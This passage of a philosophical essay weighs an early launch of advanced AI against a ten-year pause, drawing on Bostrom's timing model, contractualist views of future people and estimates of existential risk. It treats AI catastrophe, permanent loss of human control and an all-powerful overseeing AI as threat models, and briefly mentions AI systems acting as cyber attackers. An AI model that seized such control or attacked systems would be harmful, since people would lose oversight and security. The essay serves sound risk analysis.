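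On the ex ante view, the woman's complaint outweighs the patient's in a one-to-one comparison only if her stake is more than four times his. If a cure would give him fifteen more years, he loses six expected years from the pause (40% of fifteen). Her complaint is equally strong if she would lose the equivalent of sixty good years in a ruined world, since 10% of sixty is also six. A collapse in which many children died young and the survivors went hungry might be that bad, but a loss of control that left people comfortable but powerless probably wouldn't. If AI also slowed ageing, so that the patient gained fifty years, he would lose twenty expected years. She could then lose no more than eight (10% of an eighty-year life), unless the same technology would have lengthened her life too.

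Assuming an even chance of a cure is also generous. A system launched today might help a patient with nine years left but not one with nine months. If the chance of a cure were one in eight, the patient would lose ten points from the pause, as many as the future person loses from the launch. A pause on the most general systems could also let narrower ones keep working on cancer. If those gave him a 30% chance during the ten years, he would again lose only ten points by waiting. Contractualists compare each principle with its alternatives, so a developer can't rely on the patient's complaint when there is a safer way to help him.

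A principle that permitted this launch would also permit similar ones later, because every generation has dying patients. If developers launched five new technologies for such patients' sake, each at a 20% risk of catastrophe, later people would have a 33% chance of escaping catastrophe, compared with 59% if developers had waited each time and faced a 10% risk. That 26-point gap is much closer to the patient's 40 points. But future people fall ill too, and the same principle would bring some of them cures sooner.

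If none of this closes the gap, the difference between creating a danger and failing to cure someone would have to make the woman's complaint more than four times as strong. The only alternative is to count how many people have each complaint, which some contractualists do when the complaints are fairly close in strength. Rethink Priorities argues that a rescuer should save a large enough number of people from permanent paraplegia rather than save one person, Nora, from death. No number of paper cuts would justify letting her die. A ten-point risk of a ruined life is much closer to a forty-point chance of survival than 0.005% is to Arthur's near-certain death, so numbers could count here even if they don't in Curran's case. There would be many patients too, but only ten years' worth of them would die because of the pause, while every generation after a permanent catastrophe would have to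 live with it.

### Who can complain of extinction?

If the catastrophe is extinction, the woman will never be born. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) explain in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* why that is a problem for contractualists. If only individuals' reasons count, the value of a future life has to rest on some interest of the person who would live it, but it's hard to see what interest anyone has neglected if that person never exists.

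Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks contractualists owe something to future people. Her thesis, *What we owe to future people*, argues that the differences between contemporaries and later generations don't justify leaving anyone out. But *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) considers four things that might make extinction wrong: millions of people would never be born, civilisation and rational life would disappear, living people would suffer pain or early death, and they would suffer psychologically. Only the last two are personal complaints, so on her view only they can explain why extinction would be wrong.

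This has the odd result that extinction gives later generations no complaint, while a catastrophe that leaves survivors gives every later generation one. Suppose half the transition risk is a risk of extinction, so that an early launch carries a 10% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of collapse, and a later one carries 5% of each. If anyone is alive in 2090, the chance that they live in a collapsed world is about 11% after an early launch and 5% after a pause. The pause now lowers the woman's risk by about six percentage points instead of ten, and the patient's complaint is nearly seven times as strong as hers. Kumar similarly concludes in a footnote that if a community wrongly endangers later people and nobody turns out to exist later, its choice was still wrong but wronged no later person.

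The dead may have a complaint against the risk. Kaczmarek and Beard (2022), in *Do We Owe the Past a Future*, defend the Unfinished Business Account. Many earlier people made great sacrifices, beyond what duty required, so that later people could have something better. Letting humanity die out would wrong them by squandering those sacrifices, even though it makes nothing worse for them. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whose Western University page lists the question among her current research projects, doubts that this creates a duty to prevent extinction. A grandmother who went hungry to send her grandson to university has some reason to object if he drops out, but few people would think he must finish the degree at any cost. The sacrifices of the dead are likewise a reason against risking humanity's future, but probably not one strong enough to outweigh a living person's chance of survival.

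The living have a much stronger complaint about extinction. A six-year-old who would otherwise live to eighty-six loses eighty years if an early launch kills everyone, and seventy if a launch ten years later does. Her expected loss is sixteen years from the early launch (20% of eighty) and seven from the later one (10% of seventy), so the ten-year pause saves her nine expected years. The patient who would gain fifteen years from a cure loses six expected years from the pause, or about five after allowing for the chance that an early launch would kill him even sooner than his cancer. The child's complaint is therefore stronger than his, and would remain so unless a cure gave him more than about twenty-five extra years. These sums leave out anything the child might gain from having advanced AI ten years earlier.

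## Do future people stand to gain from advanced AI or only to lose?

The woman born in 2090 has a complaint against an early launch, but she might also owe her health and comfort to advanced AI, so a developer could fairly ask that her gains count as well as her losses. If launching early benefited her enough, she might even prefer its 20% risk to the 10% risk of launching ten years later. That depends on what advanced AI could do for her and how much of that benefit she would lose because of the delay.

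### What later generations could gain

The most obvious gain is in medicine. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a superintelligent system to speed up biology enough to cure every disease and reverse ageing. He imagines doctors regrowing neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease, and cancer treatments that kill every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has a similar hope, which Häggström describes as a century of scientific progress in a decade. Later generations could also be far richer if machines did most of the work, and they could understand things nobody understands today.

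A launch that avoids catastrophe might still do little for the woman. Commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objects that Bostrom compares ordinary lives, very long lives and death, but leaves out a future in which a few powerful people control the AI and everyone else lives in permanent servitude. Later generations would suffer most from that. Very long lives could also work against her, because the people who own and run things today might still do so in 2090. And some people doubt that a world without work would be good to live in. Bostrom defended such a world in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, though Häggström suspects that most readers would find his scenarios repellent. But even readers who dislike them would probably want a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

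If AI made it possible to feed and house many more people, a developer might want to count their existence as a gain too. On person-affecting views, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, so a couple who decide against having a happy child do nothing bad. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* also gives the opposing intuition, that the child's life would have contained joy, knowledge and love, the things that make any life worth having. A developer can adopt either intuition but has to be consistent, and so cannot count billions of extra happy people as a benefit of AI while denying that extinction is a loss to future people.

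### Having AI at all and having it early

Launching advanced AI ten years earlier would do little for someone born in 2090. If the century of progress Amodei describes took ten years, it would be complete by 2036 after an early launch and by 2046 after a ten-year pause, both decades before that person's birth. Similarly, someone born in 1990 benefits greatly from antibiotics but would hardly be worse off if penicillin had reached the public in 1955 instead of 1945.

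Progress might not stop there, and then a pause would leave her world permanently ten years behind, so that she would have in 2090 what she could have had in 2080. An early launch might also have saved people she would have liked to know, such as her great-grandparents. But these gains have to be weighed against ten percentage points of risk. If AI let people live 1,400 years, as Bostrom supposes, she would lose nearly all of those years in a catastrophe, so ten points of risk would take up to 140 years off her life expectancy. A ten-year head start is very unlikely to be worth that much to her.

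Children born during the pause have more to gain from an early launch. A boy born in 2030 who develops leukaemia at three could die for lack of a treatment that an early launch would have produced. But even if one in twenty-five children born in 2030 died before 2036, a child born that year would have an 86% chance of reaching the good outcome after a pause (96% of 90%), compared with 80% after an early launch.

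### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom asks how large a risk people alive today should accept for the sake of longer lives. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

Suppose the only options are to launch immediately or never, and that a failed launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives each person an average of 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of success, while never launching gives 40. Launching therefore lengthens the average life if its chance of success is above 40/1,400, or just under 3%, which means a chance of killing everyone below about 97%.

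The break-even risk depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. If it added only 20, so that the average person had 60 left, the break-even risk would be one in three. If all 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, it would be two in three. Bostrom considers his assumptions conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides.

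Almost nobody who supports a pause wants to wait forever, so the analysis also covers how long to wait. In the basic version of this model, 2.5% of people die each year until the launch, and safety work lowers the risk of disaster by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting another year therefore reduces the risk, but the people who die that year miss the benefits of a successful launch. Everyone else gains one more ordinary year, which hardly matters next to the 1,400 years at stake.

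Bostrom's formula implies that waiting is worthwhile only while the remaining risk is above (*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *r*), where *m* is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *n* is the rate after a success (1/1,400) and *r* is the yearly rate at which the risk shrinks. If safety work achieves nothing, *r* is zero and the threshold is about 97% again. If safety work reduces the risk very quickly, a short wait is enough. Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and shrinks at a moderate pace. For instance, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its value each year, the best wait is about nine years, and the risk at launch is still 32%.

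### The invented choice in Bostrom's model

A 20% risk that halves in ten years falls by about 7% a year. At that rate, the average living person does best with an immediate launch if the risk is below about 26%, as it is here. A one-year pause would lower the risk by 1.3 percentage points, but deaths during that year would take two points off the average person's 80% chance of living to see a successful launch.

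The comparison over the whole ten years gives the same result, ignoring the chance that something other than AI causes a catastrophe in the meantime. Launching now gives the average living person an 80% chance of reaching the good outcome. If the developer waits, that person has a 78% chance of surviving the ten years and then a 90% chance that the launch succeeds, or about 70% overall. Someone born after both possible launch dates doesn't have to survive the pause, so her chance is 80% if the developer launches now and 90% if it waits. On these numbers, the pause lowers the average living person's chance by about ten percentage points and raises the later person's by ten.

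Assuming a steady death rate exaggerates the conflict, though. If one person in 40 died every year, about 200 million of the eight billion people now alive would die in the first year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. His rate is right for the average remaining lifespan, but it puts too many deaths in the near future, because most people die old. At the actual rate, roughly 8% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year pause, not 22%. The average living person would then have about an 83% chance of reaching the good outcome by waiting, slightly better than the 80% from launching now.

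| Person | Chance of surviving ten years | Good outcome if the launch is now | Good outcome if it is in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, at Bostrom's death rate | 78% | 80% | 70% |
| Average person, at about the actual death rate | 92% | 80% | 83% |
| Someone with an even chance of living ten years | 50% | 80% | 45% |
| Healthy six-year-old in a rich country | Over 99% | 80% | About 90% |
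| Person born in 2090 | Not applicable | 80% | 90% |

In this example, waiting is better for anyone with more than an 89% chance of surviving the decade, which includes most people under fifty in rich countries. The main conflict is therefore between the old and seriously ill, who need an early launch, and nearly everyone else, including people not yet born.

### The old, the sick and the worst off

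Bostrom also concludes that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than other people, as should the poor and the miserable, who have less to lose. He adds that the best launch date would be earlier still under the many theories of social policy that give extra weight to the worst off.

Bostrom rejects the reply that further years matter less to someone who has already had a full life of seventy years, a view he calls the "full cup". People may tire of life at eighty because they are ill and lonely, and a treatment that restored their youth would change that. Even now, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over eighty in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health.

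Bostrom prefers to judge how unlucky people are by the total length of their lives. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with the same genetic condition, both of whom will die at thirty unless they get the only dose of a drug. Their claims to it seem equally strong, although one has already lived twice as long. By this standard, a future woman who dies at thirty-five in a collapsed world is much unluckier than a man who dies of cancer at seventy-five. Bostrom's calculations leave her out because they cover only existing people. If they included her, his standard would give her claim more weight than the man's.

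The conflict also affects which decisions leaders can safely be trusted to make. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised to find that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept higher risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, an ageing head of state who would not launch at a 40% risk might launch once a new technique cut the risk to 15%, although later generations would be better off if he waited until it fell to 2%.

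A pause can sometimes benefit both present and future people. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks and months after a very advanced system exists, when researchers can test the system itself instead of guessing about it. He therefore often favours a short pause at that stage, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If a year of such testing cut the risk from 20% to 12%, even people with the one-in-40 yearly chance of dying that he assumes would gain from waiting, because their chance of reaching the good outcome would rise from 80% to 86%.

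Better medicine developed without superintelligence would also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay the launch for fifty years. Most people now alive could then expect to live to see it, and their risk of dying before the launch would be lower than their current risk of dying over ten years. Some of his readers proposed freezing the bodies of the dying in the hope of reviving them later. He agrees that progress on this would justify a slower pace, but notes that very few people have ever wanted to be frozen.

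### Do people want to live as long as possible?

Häggström doubts that most people want what Bostrom's model measures. If someone asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he thinks the person would most likely be baffled rather than answer 20% or even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people misunderstand their own interests, and particularly bad if pursuing long life means accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies.

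In the online discussion, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit made the related objection that a count of healthy years leaves out other things ordinary people want, which include happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, and thought AI might help them understand the world by explaining it better. He also argued that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. But he acknowledged that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had set aside.

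That omission matters a great deal for future people. Concern for parents can balance concern for children only among people alive now. Someone who cares about her descendants in 2200 has a reason to want a safer launch, but caring about her ancestors from 1800 gives her no reason to want a faster one, because they are already dead.

It is unclear how much people care about distant descendants. One participant in the discussion pointed to falling birth rates and to a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked directly did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad. Another answered that governments plan nuclear waste storage centuries ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on that than on the comfort of people alive now, and often leave their successors large debts. People probably do care, but not very much. But a fairly small sacrifice could be enough.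 By Bostrom's formula and at his death rate, waiting ten years in the invented choice would cut the average living person's expected life from 1,120 years to 990. Anyone willing to give up about 12% of a very long life for all later generations would wait.

### The exclusion of future generations

The title of Bostrom's paper limits it to "existing people", and he leaves the interests of possible future generations to later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom answer charges of recklessness by saying he only worked out where one point of view leads. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which point of view to publish first, since the work on future generations might come too late.

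Bostrom replied to objections of this kind in the online discussion that he would not endorse the paper's point of view as the whole truth. He said it could have one voice among several in a "moral parliament", and that philosophers often study one view at a time. Häggström accuses him of ignoring consent, to which Bostrom replied that people can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. His 2003 paper instead started from the assumption that future generations count fully, and showed that even a very long delay can then be worthwhile if it makes a permanent catastrophe less likely. The best delay can therefore be ten months or ten thousand years, depending mostly on whom one counts.

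Another objection in the discussion is that earlier generations could have reasoned the same way. Suppose someone in 1800 had offered everyone then alive a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 97% chance of immediate death. They had shorter lives ahead of them than people do now, so by Bostrom's simple comparison they should have accepted. Almost certainly, no one born since would then have existed. People today are the future people of that example, and it is hard to believe that their predecessors would have been entitled to gamble with the whole future. Bostrom replied that voters and governments take a narrower view than his, since they care little about people in distant centuries or even in other countries. That may describe politics accurately, but it does not justify the gamble.

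Another reader found a problem in a footnote where Bostrom says his risk figure can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If so, the formula that favours a 97% risk of killing everyone equally favours killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous, yet it would be better for future people than the 97% risk of killing everyone, because 240 million survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody.

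Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only that life expectancy rises at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model ignores how the benefits are distributed and that extra years may be worth less to people who already have many. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances. These replies weaken the comparison between the two deals. But each also relies on a consideration that life expectancy leaves out, and once such considerations count, the interests of later generations can count too.

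### Is the danger to the living enough?

Häggström argued in 2025 that the case against dangerous AI doesn't need to include future generations. He has some sympathy for longtermism but came to see it as "an impractical detour". He asks why we should argue about people who might live a million years from now if AI threatens to kill everyone alive today by 2030.

This is right when the pause is good for living people too. At the actual death rate, the average living person has about an 8% chance of dying during a ten-year pause. The pause is still better for them if it reduces a 20% risk from AI to below about 13%, as it does in the invented choice. Even at Bostrom's higher death rate, waiting is better for the average living person unless a successful launch would give people more than about 89 further years of life. Someone who expects AI to bring better cancer drugs but no cure for ageing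 therefore has reason to want a pause, even without considering 2090.

The case for waiting needs to appeal to future people when the danger is smaller. If the risk is 2% now and would be 1% in ten years, the average living person has a 98% chance of the good outcome from launching now and about 91% from waiting, because they might die before the launch. Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% chance of extinction to get AI, would have good reason to launch. A person born in 2090 would still gain from waiting, but only by one percentage point. The appeal to future people is also needed if the harm would come late. A slow loss of human control that became complete only in 2100 would hardly affect most adults alive today, who might enjoy the benefits of AI until they died.

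### Which decision gives future people nothing?

Future people do stand to gain from advanced AI. If Bostrom's hopes are right, they could gain more than the living, because they would enjoy its benefits from birth. Someone who would otherwise live eighty years would even be better off, on average, with a launch that carried a 90% risk than with no AI ever. But people born well after 2036 would gain almost nothing from a launch now instead of one in ten years, because they would get nearly the same benefits either way and launching now would double the risk.

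Future people don't all want the same delay, either. Suppose the danger kept halving every ten years and nothing else threatened the world. By 2086 it would be about 0.3%, and the woman born in 2090 would be better off with a launch that year than in 2036. Almost every adult alive today would be dead by then. A man born in 2190 would do slightly better still if the launch waited another century. Bostrom worries that a pause could become permanent this way, if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting and each new group found its own reasons for delay. But the extra century would lower the risk to the man born in 2190 by at most 0.3 percentage points, and someone dying of cancer in 2095 would have a far stronger complaint against the delay.

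## Could AI make future people safer by reducing other risks?

While a developer delays launch for ten years to make its AI system safer, a pandemic or a nuclear war could ruin the world. A woman born in 2090 would have to live with that catastrophe, as she would with a failed launch, without having consented to either. If advanced AI could permanently remove such dangers, refusing to build it would also put her future at risk.

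Bostrom argues that people who give up superintelligence stay exposed to other existential risks, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. He therefore denies that the choice is "between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture". He compares this to a heart patient who refuses a dangerous bypass operation but still runs a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack. An aligned system could warn leaders about the consequences of their decisions, help states avoid war and counter new biological weapons. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* sets out a more ambitious version of the claim, in which aligned AI lets civilisation spread beyond the Earth and withstand later threats.

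In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson recalls the activists of the 1970s and 1980s who thought they were saving the world by fighting nuclear power. In his view, the activists made nuclear power so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel instead, and later generations will suffer the consequences. The parallel with AI is loose, because even a terrible reactor accident leaves most of the world able to respond, but it shows that refusing a frightening technology can endanger future people too.

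Refusing AI forever looks especially bad over long periods because other risks accumulate. If other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of permanent catastrophe every year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of avoiding one for the next century but only about a 37% chance of avoiding one for the next thousand years.

### When is waiting safer?

Suppose a family lives under an unstable slope that could bury their house any night. They can leave by an icy mountain road, which is dangerous, but they need to drive it only once. The slope is like background risk, the yearly chance of permanent catastrophe from sources other than the arrival of very advanced AI. The road is like transition risk, the one-time chance of such a catastrophe from that arrival. If the ice is melting, the family may do best to wait, but it would be foolish to wait for all of it to melt if the slope might collapse first.

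Binder (2021) makes the same comparison with a mathematical model. It assumes that a developer can launch whenever it likes, that an aligned system ends all further danger, and that an unaligned one kills everyone. The chance of a good outcome is then the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. Each year of waiting lowers the chance of surviving until the launch because of background risk, but raises the chance of success if safety work is going well. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of success grows by a larger percentage each year than the chance of survival falls. The best time to launch is when those percentages are equal.

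If background risk is a constant *b* and transition risk shrinks at a steady yearly rate *r*, the highest transition risk worth accepting is *b*/(*b* + *r*). This resembles the threshold in Bostrom's life-expectancy model, except that *b* is the chance that everyone dies together, which is far lower than one person's chance of dying. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a transition risk that shrinks by 10% a year, the limit is about 1%. At the same rate of decline, a government that put its own yearly risk from nuclear attack at 1% would accept up to about 9%.

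In the model, there is also a limit to how long anyone should wait, however dangerous the system is. If a launch today had an 80% chance of success and background risk stayed at 0.1% a year, it would not be worth waiting more than about 223 years, even for a system that was certain to be safe.

In the hypothetical choice, launching immediately gives an 80% chance of avoiding permanent catastrophe. Waiting gives 90% multiplied by the chance of getting through the ten years without a permanent catastrophe from another cause. The two options are equally safe if that chance is 0.80/0.90, or about 89%, which corresponds to a background risk of about 1.2% a year. If background risk is lower, waiting is safer. At 1.2% a year, dangers other than AI would have a 69% chance of causing a permanent catastrophe within a century.

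### How dangerous is the world without advanced AI?

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance of each danger over the next hundred years. His estimates count anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which is a wider category than permanent catastrophe. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists most of them. Ord put the chance at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He put it at 1 in 50 for a group of other man-made dangers, including nanotechnology and dystopian governments, and 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers. According to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, his estimates were 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones.

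If these dangers are independent, their combined risk is about 9% over the century, or 0.09% a year. More than half of that comes from the unforeseen dangers and the mixed group, which are the hardest to estimate. Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Tripling them all gives about 0.3% a year, still only a quarter of the break-even rate.

Ord (2024), in *The Precipice revisited*, judged that climate risk was falling, but that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race had made nuclear war more likely. His earlier estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war was so low that a tenfold increase would add only about 0.01 percentage points a year.

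In the newest forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel also considered a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such an event from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one related to AI. That leaves roughly 5% for other causes, or 0.07% a year. Humanity might well recover from losing a tenth of its people, so the chance of a permanent catastrophe from these other causes is probably lower.

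The philosopher David Thorstad cites two gloomier estimates in *High risk, low reward*. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing by 2100, and participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median 19% chance of human extinction by then. The last column of the table shows each estimate spread evenly over the years it covers.

| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Estimate | Yearly rate |
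|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | Collapse of civilisation | 50% by 2100 | 0.7% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction from any cause | 19% by 2100 | 0.2% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | 1 in 6 over a century | 0.2% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, excluding AI | About 9% over a century | 0.09% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of people die, any cause | 15% by 2100 | 0.2% |
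| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of people die, excluding AI | About 5% by 2100 | 0.07% |
| Break-even rate in the invented choice | Permanent catastrophe, excluding AI | 69% over a century | 1.2% |

None of these estimates has a track record either, but even Rees's figure, which may include collapses that later people could recover from, is well below the break-even rate.

The exact background risk matters less than how much safer a pause makes the launch. At Ord's 0.09% a year, a ten-year pause carries a 0.9% chance of some other catastrophe, so it is safer overall if it cuts the transition risk from 20% to 19.3% or less. The pause in the invented choice easily does so, but a pause might not if safety research stalled or rivals carried on.

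### Which generations would be safer?

The argument that AI could reduce other risks works better against never building advanced AI than against a ten-year pause. Even against never building it, the argument is weak for people born this century. At Ord's rate, a world without advanced AI has about a 94% chance of avoiding permanent catastrophe until the woman's birth in 2090. That chance is 80% if AI is launched now and 89% if it is launched in ten years. AI would therefore not make her safer, though she might want it for its medicine.

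Much later generations would benefit. If a successful launch removed all background risk, launching in ten years would make people born after about 2150 safer than never launching. Launching now would do so only for people born after about 2270. If AI only halved the background risk, launching now would not make up for its own danger until about 2520.

### Does AI lower other risks or raise them?

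Those calculations assume that AI reduces other dangers, and the 2026 forecasts offer little support for that. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Experts attribute about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow case and two-thirds in the rapid one. These medians cannot be combined exactly, but they suggest that the risk from everything else is about 5% in both cases. The experts seem to expect rapid progress to increase the risk from AI without reducing other risks much.

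The forecasts do not disprove Bostrom's claim. In the panel's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, but the forecasters did not assume that anyone had aligned it or used it to prevent wars. Some panellists also thought AI would be so involved in every route to catastrophe that it made little sense to separate its share of the risk.

Evidence on computer security also counts against the assumption that better AI automatically makes people safer. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Forecasters who expected high losses argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders, who are often stuck with old systems and staff who can be fooled. AI systems can also be the attackers, as they were at Hugging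 Face. None of this comes close to permanent catastrophe.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 leading forecasters about the yearly chance, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They expected that chance to rise substantially if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached certain levels of skill. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, two safeguards together would bring the risk back close to its original level, even if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. One of them, screening customers and their orders for suspicious requests, does not require superintelligence.

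A pause on new AI systems would leave existing ones in use. If those make an engineered pandemic more likely, background risk could rise during the pause, and a developer might offer its next system as a defence. That system could be worth having, but companies that helped create the danger could hardly claim moral credit for removing it.

### Would the protection last?

A dangerous technology can arrive safely and still pose a lasting risk. Häggström recounts how physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, though the report on the question called for further work. The test in 1945 did not ignite the atmosphere, but nuclear weapons have threatened the world ever since. Advanced AI could likewise arrive safely and then pose a risk every year. A later war could also destroy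 the computers that AI's protection depended on, and the survivors might have to face the risk of the transition to advanced AI again.

Thorstad asks how valuable it is to reduce extinction risk now if the danger never goes away. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, the expected value of its future is only four times that of one century. Halving the risk for this century alone adds only half a century's worth of value, because the survivors face a 20% risk again in the next. If the risk were 0.1% a century, the future would be worth nearly a thousand centuries. People who think the danger is very high therefore have less reason to expect a vast future, unless they also believe the danger will soon pass.

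That belief is known as the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die whatever he does and might do better to enjoy the time he has. Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, but less than three centuries if the danger lasts ten.

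Thorstad doubts two common reasons for expecting the danger to pass. One is that humanity will grow wiser, which he thinks its defenders leave too vague. The other is that economic growth will lead societies to spend more on safety, much as richer societies have often cleaned up their rivers and air. He replies that the worst dangers come from new technology rather than from consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

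A developer would need a third reason, that AI itself would end the perilous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every risk. Thorstad sets this aside as too large a question for his paper. To stop anyone anywhere from building a virus or a missile, such an entity would have to watch and overrule people everywhere. If nobody could ever remove it, humanity would have permanently lost control, which is one of the catastrophes the launch was supposed to prevent. Governments with AI might also gain this kind of power. The 2026 panel gave roughly a 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

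Thorstad's argument weakens any case for caution or speed that depends on adding up the value of an enormous future. It hardly affects the complaint of the woman born in 2090, which is about the condition of the world during her own life. Her complaint is equally strong whether humanity lasts another four centuries or a thousand.

### Trading one risk for another

Even if an early launch reduced the overall risk, it would matter who bore the new risk and who escaped the old one. Bostrom's heart patient himself risks dying in surgery to escape his own disease. Eighteenth-century doctors protected people against smallpox by deliberately infecting them, which usually caused a milder case. A patient who agreed to this likewise took a smaller risk to escape a larger one, but he could infect neighbours who had not agreed to it. They had reason to object even if the practice saved lives across the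 town.

Frontier AI resembles both cases. A person alive today faces pandemics as well as the risk of a failed launch, so in principle they could be safer on balance, as the heart patient is. Across generations, though, the people who bear the new risk are mostly different from those who gain the protection. By the calculations above, an early launch would put everyone born before about 2270 in the position of the neighbours, making them less safe than they would be with no advanced AI, for the benefit of people born later.

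The later people's gain may also not count on every view. If the other danger is extinction, a contractualist who considers only personal complaints can't say that AI saved the people of 2300 from anything.

Risks to different people cannot be offset against each other the way carbon dioxide emissions can. A company that removes as many tonnes as it emits leaves the climate roughly as it was, because one tonne has the same effect as another. But a man who gives his village a defibrillator that saves a neighbour's life does not earn the right to endanger children by speeding past the school.

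The speeding ambulance is a better comparison, because speeding creates both the protection and the danger. Most people accept ambulances that break the speed limit, but they would not accept one that drove through a playground when the road beside it was clear.

Safer alternatives may exist in this case too. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile vaccines and negotiate limits on nuclear weapons, and narrower AI systems could help with some of this. Each measure lowers background risk, so it also makes a pause safer. To justify the early launch, a developer would have to show that the remaining danger is large and that nothing safer would reduce it in time. At Ord's rate, even if the launch removed all the other danger, launching ten years earlier would add ten percentage points of risk and avoid less than one percentage point.

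### The Faust parameter

The case for accepting some risk is stronger if the risk is small. In February 2023 Aaronson proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so far as those questions have answers. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

Häggström presents the 2% differently, as a risk worth taking because AI might save humanity from other threats. That reasoning is closer to Aaronson's next essay on the subject, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, which estimated a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. Even before AI, Aaronson had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century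 far above 2%. He therefore favoured going ahead with "extreme caution".

The protective version of his argument is much stronger than the version about knowledge. At Ord's rate, a 2% transition risk equals about 22 years of background risk. If a successful launch removed all other danger, it would offset its own risk by about 2048, and the woman born in 2090 would be safer than in a world without AI. Waiting ten years to halve the 2% would gain her almost nothing, since she would have about a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe either way.

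A chance to answer questions such as what came before the Big Bang is a weaker justification for exposing everyone to a 2% risk of death, which amounts to an expected 160 million deaths among people now alive. A physicist who took that risk to find out would also be risking the lives of people who have never wondered about the question.

A 2% limit also does little to control the total risk unless it covers the whole transition. If 35 releases each carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving all of them would be about 49% (0.98³⁵). To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could carry a risk of about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

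The risks might not be independent. Perhaps all 35 systems depend on the same training method, which works either for all of them or for none. The total risk could then be little more than 2%. But a method that controls one system may fail on a more capable one, so a run of safe releases is only limited evidence that the next will be safe. A developer who wants to rely on the lower total would have to show that the releases share one risk.

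The benefits don't accumulate as the risks do. If the first system ended the danger of pandemics and nuclear war, that benefit could not justify another 2% risk from the next system.

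## Is building AI doing harm, and pausing only allowing it?

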